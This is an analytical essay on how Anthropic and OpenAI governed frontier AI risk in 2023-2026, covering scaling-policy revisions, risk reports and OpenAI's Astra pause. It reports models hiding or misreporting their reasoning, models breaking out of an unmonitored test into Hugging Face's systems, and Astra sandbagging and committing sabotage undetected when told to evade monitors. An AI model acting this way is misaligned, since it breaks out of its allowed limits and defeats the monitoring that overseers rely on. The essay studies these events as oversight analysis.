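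### Doubts about unreleased models

By late 2026, people inside AI companies disagreed about whether to release or even train their most capable models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published in Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Her sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, said the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it.

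People who shared this concern disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problem was fixable, some wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. The instruction to "keep it safe" is compatible with all three positions. Employees with direct knowledge of the risks also told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

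OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if this put it at a disadvantage. As an example, it said it had already delayed the training of a recent model so that it could improve security.

Anthropic's answer points to a weakness in any mandate that covers only releases. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released, so a veto over launches would have come too late. Neither response, as Mills reported it, included a condition that would oblige the company to stop. Her report is good evidence of serious dissent at both companies, but it can't show what share of employees agree, because her two dozen sources are a small and unrepresentative fraction of the staff.

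### Cases that never become public

Public disputes distort the picture of how companies treat safety objections. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff raise 100 objections in a year and managers accept 60 and overrule 40. Employees are more likely to go to the press when they are overruled, so outsiders hear about 4 of the overruled objections and 1 of the accepted ones. Managers then appear to overrule 80 per cent of objections instead of 40. Neither figure includes hazards that nobody raised, so public cases can exaggerate open conflict while understating neglect.

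Both compliance and neglect can go unnoticed outside an organisation. Without the lawsuit in which Kolter testified, the public might still not know that his committee had delayed any models. Nahar and colleagues learned of the ignored templates only because the organisation let them into its meetings, since nobody there had resigned or leaked a document over them.

Interviews are also selective, and it is hard to tell which way this biases the results. Frustrated people may be keener to talk, and snowball sampling can lead researchers from them to like-minded friends. But the people with the most serious complaints may have the strictest confidentiality agreements. OpenAI once required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep equity they had already earned, but has since removed the policy, according to The Information.

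Companies' internal reporting channels could fill some of this gap, but *Call on AI Companies*, a post supporting a campaign for whistleblowers, found that no major AI company publishes data on what happens to the reports. Many employees did not know about the channels, understand them or trust them. When the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) asked companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one responded with a cease-and-desist letter. AIWI and Coventry University have since developed a survey of AI company employees. They do not plan to compare companies, and the respondents may again be untypical.

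A company could provide better evidence without revealing technical secrets by publishing how many safety objections its staff raised each year, how many changed a decision, and how long the resulting delays lasted. Outside auditors would need to check a sample, including some launches that nobody objected to, because a company could otherwise improve its figures by discouraging objections.

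## Anthropic's if-then policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's public record of writing, using and rewriting an if-then policy is longer than any other AI company's. It adopted the first version in September 2023, acted on one of the policy's triggers in May 2025 and dropped its implied promise to pause in February 2026. Most of what outsiders know about this comes from the company and its employees, though some of them have been frank about what went wrong.

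### Safety levels and the implied pause

The Responsible Scaling Policy grouped precautions into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Level 2 covered the models Anthropic had in 2023. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to move to level 3, which required stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. The first version also had a trigger for models that could keep themselves running and copy themselves.

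*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic as writing that its scheme implied a commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to protect them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

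Anthropic described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, so the policy didn't set out what the company would do if its models reached those higher levels. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had been hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. The company originally promised to write the conditions for going beyond level 3 by the time it reached level 3. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in March 2025, two months before reaching level 3, it withdrew its promise to prepare the next level's tests. It said it did so because dangerous abilities don't come neatly grouped into levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

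The policy's detailed rules caused problems too. After the first year, Anthropic reported several small breaches. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out everything a model can do. It had also promised a sixfold buffer, so that a model that passed would stay below the threshold even if Anthropic scaled it up six times, but nobody knew how to measure it with confidence. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and responded partly by loosening the rules. It extended the testing interval from three months to six because the shorter interval had led teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

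### Acting without proof of danger

In October 2024 Anthropic also moved from relying on tests specified in advance to requiring itself to make a positive case that a model was still far enough from a threshold. A lack of evidence therefore counted in favour of stronger protection.

Seven months later Anthropic activated level 3 on that basis. It could no longer argue convincingly that its model posed little risk of helping people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons, but it hadn't shown that the risk was high. Its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, but a good score on biology questions doesn't show that a novice could build a weapon with the model's help. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

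The level 3 safeguards against misuse work in layers, according to the plan Anthropic published in 2024. Staff first decide who gets which kind of access. Classifiers, which are separate AI models that recognise dangerous content, then check each request and the answer as the main model writes it. Other classifiers review conversations afterwards. A model that is cheap to run scans for anything suspicious, and a stronger one examines what it finds. Staff also watch for new jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model past its safeguards, and try to block them quickly.

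In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that level 3 security had to protect against. The policy had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a jailbreak, not from an employee stealing the model. That argument is reasonable for weapons a novice might try to build. But the change also removed a requirement that Anthropic might have failed to meet, just as it was about to matter, as Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts.

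### What the policy changed inside the company

Anthropic says that the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers and that level 3 proved feasible at a reasonable cost. Holden Karnofsky, whose 2024 essay promoted if-then commitments, joined the company full-time in January 2025 and worked mainly on the policy. He believes Anthropic's models would not have become so hard to jailbreak for weapons work without a policy like this one.

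His explanation is largely about coordination. Researchers had to build the classifiers, and engineers had to run them in the company's products without making those products slow or expensive. Someone had to decide which customers deserved exemptions, and the companies that host Anthropic's models had to run the same filters. These people had different managers, priorities and opinions about what was dangerous. A public requirement gave them a common goal, and a senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, tracked progress towards it across departments. The policy worked here as a forcing function, a commitment that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise put off.

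Staff also wrote a report in May 2025 explaining to the board and the public why they thought the safeguards met the standard. Karnofsky found that gathering the evidence in one place exposed the weakest points. Later, when someone proposed relaxing a safeguard, colleagues would point out that the company would have to justify the change in the next update. The finance officers in the accounting experiments seem to have responded to similar pressure when they imagined defending their choices to an auditor.

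All this evidence comes from people who ran the policy, and nobody can observe how Anthropic would have behaved without it. Karnofsky himself is unsure whether protection against these jailbreaks was worth so much effort.

### The zone of ambiguity

The thresholds did much less to persuade outsiders. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed one, the evidence would help convince governments and other companies to act. Instead, it ended up in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", where it could not show either that a model was safe or that it was dangerous.

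Suppose, to use invented numbers, that tests lead experts to think the chance of a model giving real help to a weapon-maker is somewhere between 2 and 30 per cent. A company that must add safeguards unless it can show that the chance is below 5 per cent has to add them. But it has little evidence to convince anyone else to act, and a government that will intervene only if someone shows that the chance is above 20 per cent has no reason to do so.

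A precautionary trigger works well in this zone if the safeguard is manageable, as the classifiers were. A trigger that requires a halt, which might last for years, is much harder to accept, because failing to prove a model safe would be enough to stop the company. Anthropic expected to face that problem at the higher levels. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security capable of stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

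### Karnofsky's account of the pressure

Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and published a long personal account of it on 24 February 2026, the day the new version took effect. He was defending his own project, but he also described problems that a company would normally keep private.

Staff disagreed about what "ASL-3 security" meant. Some thought it required making even a skilled engineer with authorised access unable to steal the model's weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others had a much lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably would have met without some of its most prominent new controls, such as limits on how quickly data could leave its systems. He worries that the attention to such controls drew effort away from the duller work of making the company more secure in general. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts such a diversion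 of effort.

He also described an "enormous amount of pressure" to judge that models were below the next thresholds and that safeguards were on track. Declaring a threshold crossed could have forced Anthropic to stop or slow down alone, and he saw little public benefit in that. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgments, but he helped to make or defend them, and people under pressure often believe they have resisted it. His testimony is therefore much weaker evidence that the pressure had no effect, though it is strong evidence that the pressure existed.

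Karnofsky concluded that a target works best as a forcing function when it is ambitious but achievable. Resistance to jailbreaks was such a target, unlike the goals for the higher levels. He saw staff respond to those goals either by considering ideas that were unlikely to work or by continuing with gradual improvements and hoping that the threshold was far away. He compared this to a runner, who goes faster when trying to beat a personal record than when trying to beat the world record.

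The argument covers how to get work out of an organisation, but not how to keep a danger within limits. A company can meet every achievable target and still have safeguards too weak for the model it has built. Karnofsky accepts this. He doesn't believe voluntary policies can keep the risk very low, and he never saw a long voluntary pause as one of their main purposes.

### Version 3.0 and its revisions

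Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that, if AI begins to speed up AI research dramatically, every developer show that even the best-funded states could not steal or misuse that developer's models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises projects such as experimental security research and central records of all its important AI development work.

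Two new documents support this. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out public goals that are not "hard commitments", and Anthropic grades its own progress towards them. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, Anthropic has to estimate the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous, the board must approve it too, along with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to choose some of its directors.

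| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Set up the safety levels and the implied pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaced tests fixed in advance with a case that the model is far from a threshold |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Dropped the promise to prepare the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded all sophisticated insiders from level 3 security |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Replaced the implied pause with goals, Risk Reports and some external review |
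| 3.1 | April 2026 | Stated that Anthropic may still pause whenever it sees fit |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let the Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrowed the threshold for automated research and required disclosure of every redaction |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has, or will soon have, a model that passes the research threshold and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon match it, Anthropic will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will also delay until its own protection is as good. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless,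 which is the situation Anthropic says it expects. The company also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, so it may not know when either promise applies.

Anthropic had been broadening the escape clause for years. GovAI notes that the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor close to causing a global catastrophe. The second allowed it if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Both versions set strict requirements and permitted exceptions, whereas version 3.0 sets weaker requirements and strengthens them if the rest of the industry does the same or if Anthropic is clearly ahead.

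### The objection about broken promises

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as writing that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. When a sceptic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the sceptic of not having read the policy.

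Hubinger has since answered that he was describing where the lines were, and never said that the company couldn't move them. The policy always allowed revisions. But a line offers little protection if the company can move it as it approaches, and a sceptic who asked when Anthropic would pause probably wanted to know more than where the line currently was. Drake Thomas, another employee, went further than Hubinger. He conceded that the early text and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were, and said that this reflected poor judgement.

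Not all the critics want the old policy back. Habryka considers it unworkable, and Mowshowitz thinks it better to abandon a promise openly than to break it quietly when it becomes hard to keep. The critics object that Anthropic gained goodwill from a promise it didn't keep, and they think it should now be harder for the company to be believed. Karnofsky would rather people judged each revision on its merits, without presuming that a loosened commitment is bad. This is harder to accept because the company making the revision also benefits from it.

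Another objection concerns Anthropic's appeal to competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz answers that every company can use this excuse. A commenter he quotes, I.M.J. McInnis, adds that Anthropic helped to create the political climate it complains about, because its leaders kept telling the public that a pause was unrealistic. Anthropic can fairly reply to the first point that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. Its reply to the second became stronger later in 2026, when its chief executive proposed laws to slow the most advanced AI development.

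Chris Painter of METR worried that without a threshold that stops the work, danger could rise gradually and never cause alarm at any particular moment, a problem he called "frog-boiling". Anthropic's main answer is the Risk Report, in which it must state the level of risk whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. GovAI doubts that a report in which Anthropic admitted to unacceptable risk but defended a release would get as much attention as a pause.

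GovAI's researchers first disliked the change, mainly because it made the release of dangerously under-protected models more likely, but they became more favourable after studying it. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they thought honesty was better than retaining a promise the company would not follow. They also valued the reports on internal models, which no other frontier company published in such a structured way. But they pointed out that Anthropic could have promised more with little added burden, for instance minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for its most capable models. This criticism is strong because neither measure depends on what competitors do.

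### The threshold for automated research

The history of one threshold shows how hard it is to keep thresholds fixed while the technology changes. In 2025 Anthropic's policy had two thresholds for AI that does AI research. A model reached the lower one if it could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic then had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

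On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the lower level. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that level and kept only the higher one. The timing is less suspicious than it looks, because Karnofsky had been pushing for a new policy for a year and Anthropic had already decided to write reports on the risk of sabotage without waiting for a model to reach the lower level. In this case Anthropic did much of the work required at that level before it removed the requirement.

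The higher level requires progress in AI to double in speed, a condition Anthropic has redefined twice since February. Its policy gives an example. If developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and also become 3 times as efficient, their combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, a gain of

9 × 9 = 81 times

In April Anthropic clarified that the threshold referred to a doubling of the rate of progress, not of researchers' productivity, which might speed up progress much less. In July it addressed a case where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut the yearly gain from 9 times to 3, but AI tools brought it back up to 9. AI would have doubled the rate of progress, because two years at the slower rate would also give 9 (3 × 3 = 9). The threshold would still not be met, because overall progress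 would be no faster than before. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold was meant to detect research that keeps accelerating, and conceded that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic nevertheless declared the threshold met four months later, in a filing for investors on 10 November, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But they leave a gap in the policy, because external review becomes compulsory when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic had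 not said that any particular model had.

Under the old policy, this declaration would have had much more serious consequences. Staff had understood the policy to require protection against state-backed thieves at this point, which Karnofsky thought impossible without a pause or something close to one. He had predicted that Anthropic would assess its models more honestly once an unwelcome answer no longer had such consequences, and the filing fits his prediction. But this is only one case, and the filing could have other explanations. Securities law gives a company reasons to disclose important facts, and news of accelerating research might make its shares more attractive to investors.

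### Risk Reports and outside reviewers

Risk Reports let readers disagree with Anthropic about specific claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its argument about models with harmful goals of their own into eight claims. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. The report also has a section on its limitations, one of which is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks.

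METR reviewed the part on automated research, with access to an unredacted version and other private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An outside review is a better check than a company's own opinion, and this one exposed the kind of disagreement that a vague threshold allows.

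Readers can't easily settle that disagreement themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe many of the gaps. The public can therefore probably trust METR's outside judgement more than Anthropic's, but it lacks the evidence to check either.

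The Roadmap has also produced results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met one goal almost three months early. The goal was to find jailbreaks for its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined, and Anthropic built an automated system to do so. This supports Karnofsky's view of achievable targets. However, Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, and meeting the goal did not require giving up a launch.

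### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. As an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

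This decision counts against the strong claim that a company without a binding trigger will never restrain itself. Anthropic's policy would have required a delay only in the two situations described in its appendix, and Amodei presented the decision as voluntary. Discretion also let the company act before anything had gone wrong and choose a measure that no earlier version of the policy had included, whereas a trigger tied to a test score might not have prompted any action.

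The delay may not have postponed dangerous AI by much, because smaller-scale research continued at Anthropic and competitors had no obligation to wait. Still, six weeks of security work could make a theft less likely.

Amodei also had a political purpose. He described the company's steps as a "demonstration of our belief in these principles", meaning five principles he was proposing for legislation, including limits on the speed of AI-driven research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) had already reported in October that Anthropic planned to publish a policy framework on the pace of development. A company that wants to influence a law has an extra reason to show restraint while lawmakers are watching, but that reason may not last.

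The announcement is vaguest about how the restraint ends. Anthropic set a minimum length for the training delay, but it paused releases until its filters against misuse improve and gave no public figure for how good they must become. The same executives who lose by waiting will decide when the filters are good enough. A written condition for resuming would have let outsiders check that decision without requiring Anthropic to predict every danger in advance.

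Mowshowitz had said in April that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period in a way that was "importantly costly". Whether six weeks counts depends on how far the company falls behind commercially and technically. One decision also doesn't show how often Anthropic considered slowing down and chose not to, or whether the old policy would have produced a longer stop. OpenAI's 2026 pause, which involved a written threshold, is a more direct test of a trigger. The hardest test of Anthropic's judgement would be a case where caution meant falling a year behind a careless rival. Its original promise to pause came closest to covering that case, and Karnofsky did not expect any frontier company to keep such a promise.

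## OpenAI's Critical threshold and the Astra pause

In August 2026, Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach the top level of the company's safety policy. At that level, the policy requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some of its work, decided within four weeks that its safeguards were adequate, and released the model. Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the company's own posts and briefings.

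### The wording of the threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* places a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity if the model can either find and develop zero-day exploits (working attacks on flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about) or plan and carry out whole attacks of a new kind. The table separates what a test can establish from what someone has to judge.

| Wording | What a test can settle | What needs judgement |
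|---|---|---|
| "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" | Whether an attack works and the flaw was unknown | Whether the model must manage every level in every system |
| "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Whether a system is in real use | How many are "many", and which are hardened or critical |
| "without human intervention" | What people did during the test | Whether setting up the model's tools counts as help |
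| "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" | Whether the whole attack succeeded | How new the strategy has to be |
| "given only a high level desired goal" | What the testers told the model | How much detail such a goal may contain |
| "halt further development" | Whether a training run has stopped | Which activities count as development |
| "Until we have specified safeguards and security controls standards" | Whether written standards exist | How demanding they have to be |

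Taken literally, the policy ends the halt once OpenAI has specified its standards, even if nobody has met them yet. A separate passage partly addresses this by requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. But the policy describes security practices only for the High level, one level below Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, pointed out that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the policy before any of its models reached the Critical level. Sixteen months later, it had not updated the policy, though one of its models might have reached that level.

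### From doubt to release

On the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests and some expert assessments, OpenAI first concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay, according to Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

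| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Main cause it gave |
|---|---|---|
| July, after the Hugging Face break-in | Stopped some research uses of its frontier models, and paused some training for two weeks | The break-in |
| 7 August | Paused Astra work that fell short of the new security requirements | Possible Critical level |
| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause and a continuing hold on its largest planned run | Both |
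| 28 August | Restarted the large run | New requirements in place |
| 1 September | Judged that Astra was Critical and its safeguards sufficient | Further tests |
| 3 September | Released Astra with its strongest cyber functions restricted | Safeguards judged sufficient |

The two-week pause affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the pause covered the newest models the company intended to release. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest planned run stayed on hold. That run was for future versions of Astra, so the hold did not by itself delay the version released in September.

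The Critical threshold describes what a model can do, but OpenAI cautiously acted when it could not rule out that Astra had reached it. It had treated GPT-5.3-Codex the same way at the High level in February. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have developed a possibly Critical model under weaker protection for another three and a half weeks.

But the doubt also let OpenAI avoid a full halt. Its policy requires extra safeguards for a model "forecasted to reach" the Critical level, but requires a halt only when a model reaches that level. On 7 August OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its new requirements, so other work on Astra could continue. When it announced on 1 September that the model was Critical, it also considered the safeguards sufficient, and it had resumed the large run four days earlier. The company never announced that it had stopped all development of Astra.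 It could argue that the requirements it began introducing on 7 August were the missing standards, so there was no longer a reason for a full halt. A critic could answer that OpenAI was still defining some of those requirements over the following weeks.

OpenAI also based its final judgement on more than a score. Astra got 100 per cent on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and experts then set Astra to work on a well-protected browser and operating system. The model found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. This is strong evidence about those two products, but OpenAI had to generalise from them to "many" critical systems. It chose the conclusion that called for more protection.

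### Who decided

Under the policy, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. In its four announcements between 7 August and 3 September, OpenAI attributed each conclusion only to "we" and did not mention the advisory group or the board's safety committee, which can halt a release. Readers cannot tell from the announcements whether the advisers wanted a longer pause or whether anyone disagreed about ending it.

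Outsiders helped attack Astra's safeguards before the release. The judgement that the safeguards were sufficient let the company go ahead, but the announcements report no outside verdict on that question.

### What the trigger changed and what the break-in changed

In July, models other than Astra broke into Hugging Face's systems. This gave OpenAI a second reason to slow down at almost the same time, so it is hard to credit the threshold with everything that followed.

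According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company first introduced strict controls on training and evaluations because of the break-in, and "soon after" concluded that Astra might be Critical. Axios reported that Michael Dalton of OpenAI's technical staff, speaking at a security conference in the week of the first Astra announcement, was already describing the company as "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

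OpenAI has not been entirely consistent about the cause. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) quoted the company as telling reporters on 18 August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that after the incident it had paused certain training for two weeks to harden its systems. Both statements can be true if the company had planned some of the safeguards earlier. Even so, the pause is poor evidence that the written trigger worked, because it seems to have been mainly a response to an accident.

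The trigger more plausibly explains the steps specific to Astra. OpenAI paused work on 7 August, applied its strictest level of security to Astra work, and monitored every use of Astra with tools, inside or outside training. A significant number of Astra projects were still on hold on 18 August, and OpenAI moved safety research into the new secure environments first. The company might have done some of this anyway, since its staff had just seen what a less capable model could do. But the policy gave OpenAI a name for the problem and a public document to act under, and the company announced the finding within a day.

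### The workload nobody was monitoring

The trigger did nothing to prevent the break-in. OpenAI already had a system for monitoring its models at work, but it had concentrated on the activities it considered riskiest, the internal use of frontier models and the largest training runs. It did not monitor every test or training run in which a model could use tools, and the models that broke out were in an unmonitored test. Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

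A rule that covers "the highest-risk work" therefore requires someone to estimate the risk before deciding what to monitor, and a model whose risk is underestimated gets less of the monitoring that might correct the estimate. OpenAI's replacement rule requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Someone still has to compare a new model's capability with Sol's, but that is easier than predicting which test will go wrong.

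Testing creates another problem for policies built on thresholds, because testers often have to remove a model's protections to find out how dangerous it is. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI's usual safeguards for released products were off during the test that led to the break-in. Later tests by OpenAI suggested that those safeguards would have prevented it. A company can therefore cause harm while it is checking whether a model has reached a threshold, but the *Preparedness Framework* attached most of its requirements to releases, large-scale internal use or the Critical level.

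### The 30-minute rule

One rule OpenAI announced on 18 August is much more precise than the Critical threshold. If OpenAI's monitoring finds a likely violation of an important security boundary, it sends a top-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

The rule sets a condition, an action, a deadline and the people responsible. If there is doubt, the activity stops unless someone can show that it is harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gets 100 such alerts, of which 5 are real. In half an hour, the teams can prove that 80 of the 95 false alarms are false and 2 of the 5 real alerts are real.

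| Rule | Real problems paused | Real problems left running | Harmless activities paused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause unless the alert is proved false | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| Pause only if the alert is proved real | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Fifteen unnecessary pauses are tolerable if a run can resume the same day. Far more is at stake at the Critical threshold, where a halt may last for weeks. That is a strong reason to expect people to follow the smaller rule, for pausing a run, more faithfully. They can also practise it, since each false alarm works as a drill, whereas the order to halt development had never come up before August.

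The rule has some weak points. The research team that helps judge an alert may also lose its own experiment to a pause, so much depends on how strictly "conclusively" is applied. OpenAI wrote that teams are "expected" to pause, which is weaker than "must". It aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so up to an hour could pass between detection and the pause. The company has not published how many alerts it has had or how many led to a pause.

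In November OpenAI described a stricter version for training. Models train offline, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that one has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). When someone orders a research process to stop, the model's output must end within 35 seconds. An automated system can act on whether a model is online, so people don't need half an hour to discuss it.

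All these rules fail if the monitoring misses the problem, and OpenAI acknowledged in *Safety overview* (2026), when it released Astra, that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes commit sabotage undetected. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to hide, and that Astra broke security restrictions less often overall. This is somewhat reassuring about how the model behaves now, but the results also mean that the 30-minute rule will be least reliable against a model that is trying to avoid it.

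### How Astra passed

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version refuses advanced hacking tasks, including writing demonstration attacks, and only a small group of testers had access to those functions at first. OpenAI acknowledged that the restriction also blocks some people who are trying to find and repair flaws before criminals find them.

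To justify the release, OpenAI published several comparisons between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests that tried to trick it into harmful hacking, while Sol refused 59 per cent. These figures exclude the separate filters around the models. In another test, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol attempted an attack in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none.

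Those are large improvements, but a record of no failures leaves room for a fairly high failure rate. If a model fails 3 per cent of the time, and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes 100 in a row is

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so a clean run of 100 can't confidently rule out a rate just below that. OpenAI made a similar point itself. Six days after the release it revised the system card to add that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

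OpenAI published Astra's results in its September announcements without the pass marks that staff are meant to set for each safeguard under its policy. A reader can see that 91.5 per cent is better than 59, but cannot tell whether the company had decided beforehand that 90 was enough or would have released the model at 80.

An earlier version of the policy had a firmer limit because it specified a test result that would prevent a release. Until April 2025, OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). This rule might not have stopped Astra, because OpenAI then repeated its tests with the safeguards switched on, a method it later called "flawed", and a well-protected Astra might have scored low enough.

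### Did the trigger work?

There is a good case that it did. OpenAI acted before it had proof, made the finding public the next day, delayed its own research and restricted functions that some customers wanted. It said the new security work had come at "great cost" and had delayed frontier research. The extra monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Forlini described the episode as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

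Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director who helped remove Sam Altman in 2023, called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for the future, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She argued that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards and no fixed delay would be right for every model. Her approval carries some weight because she has publicly doubted that AI companies can govern themselves.

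The less favourable reading is that OpenAI set its own test and quickly decided that it had passed. It chose the evaluations, wrote the standards for the safeguards after the model had come close to the threshold, and judged that it had met them. It released Astra 27 days after the first announcement of doubt and two days after the announcement that the model was Critical. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hurry, as Axios noted that both it and Anthropic were preparing for expected stock market listings.

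Speed alone is a weak objection. OpenAI had been strengthening its protections against hacking with each release since February, so it had work to build on in August, and the restrictions kept the most dangerous functions away from most users. A more serious problem is that nobody outside the company can identify a result that would have made it wait longer. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment internally.

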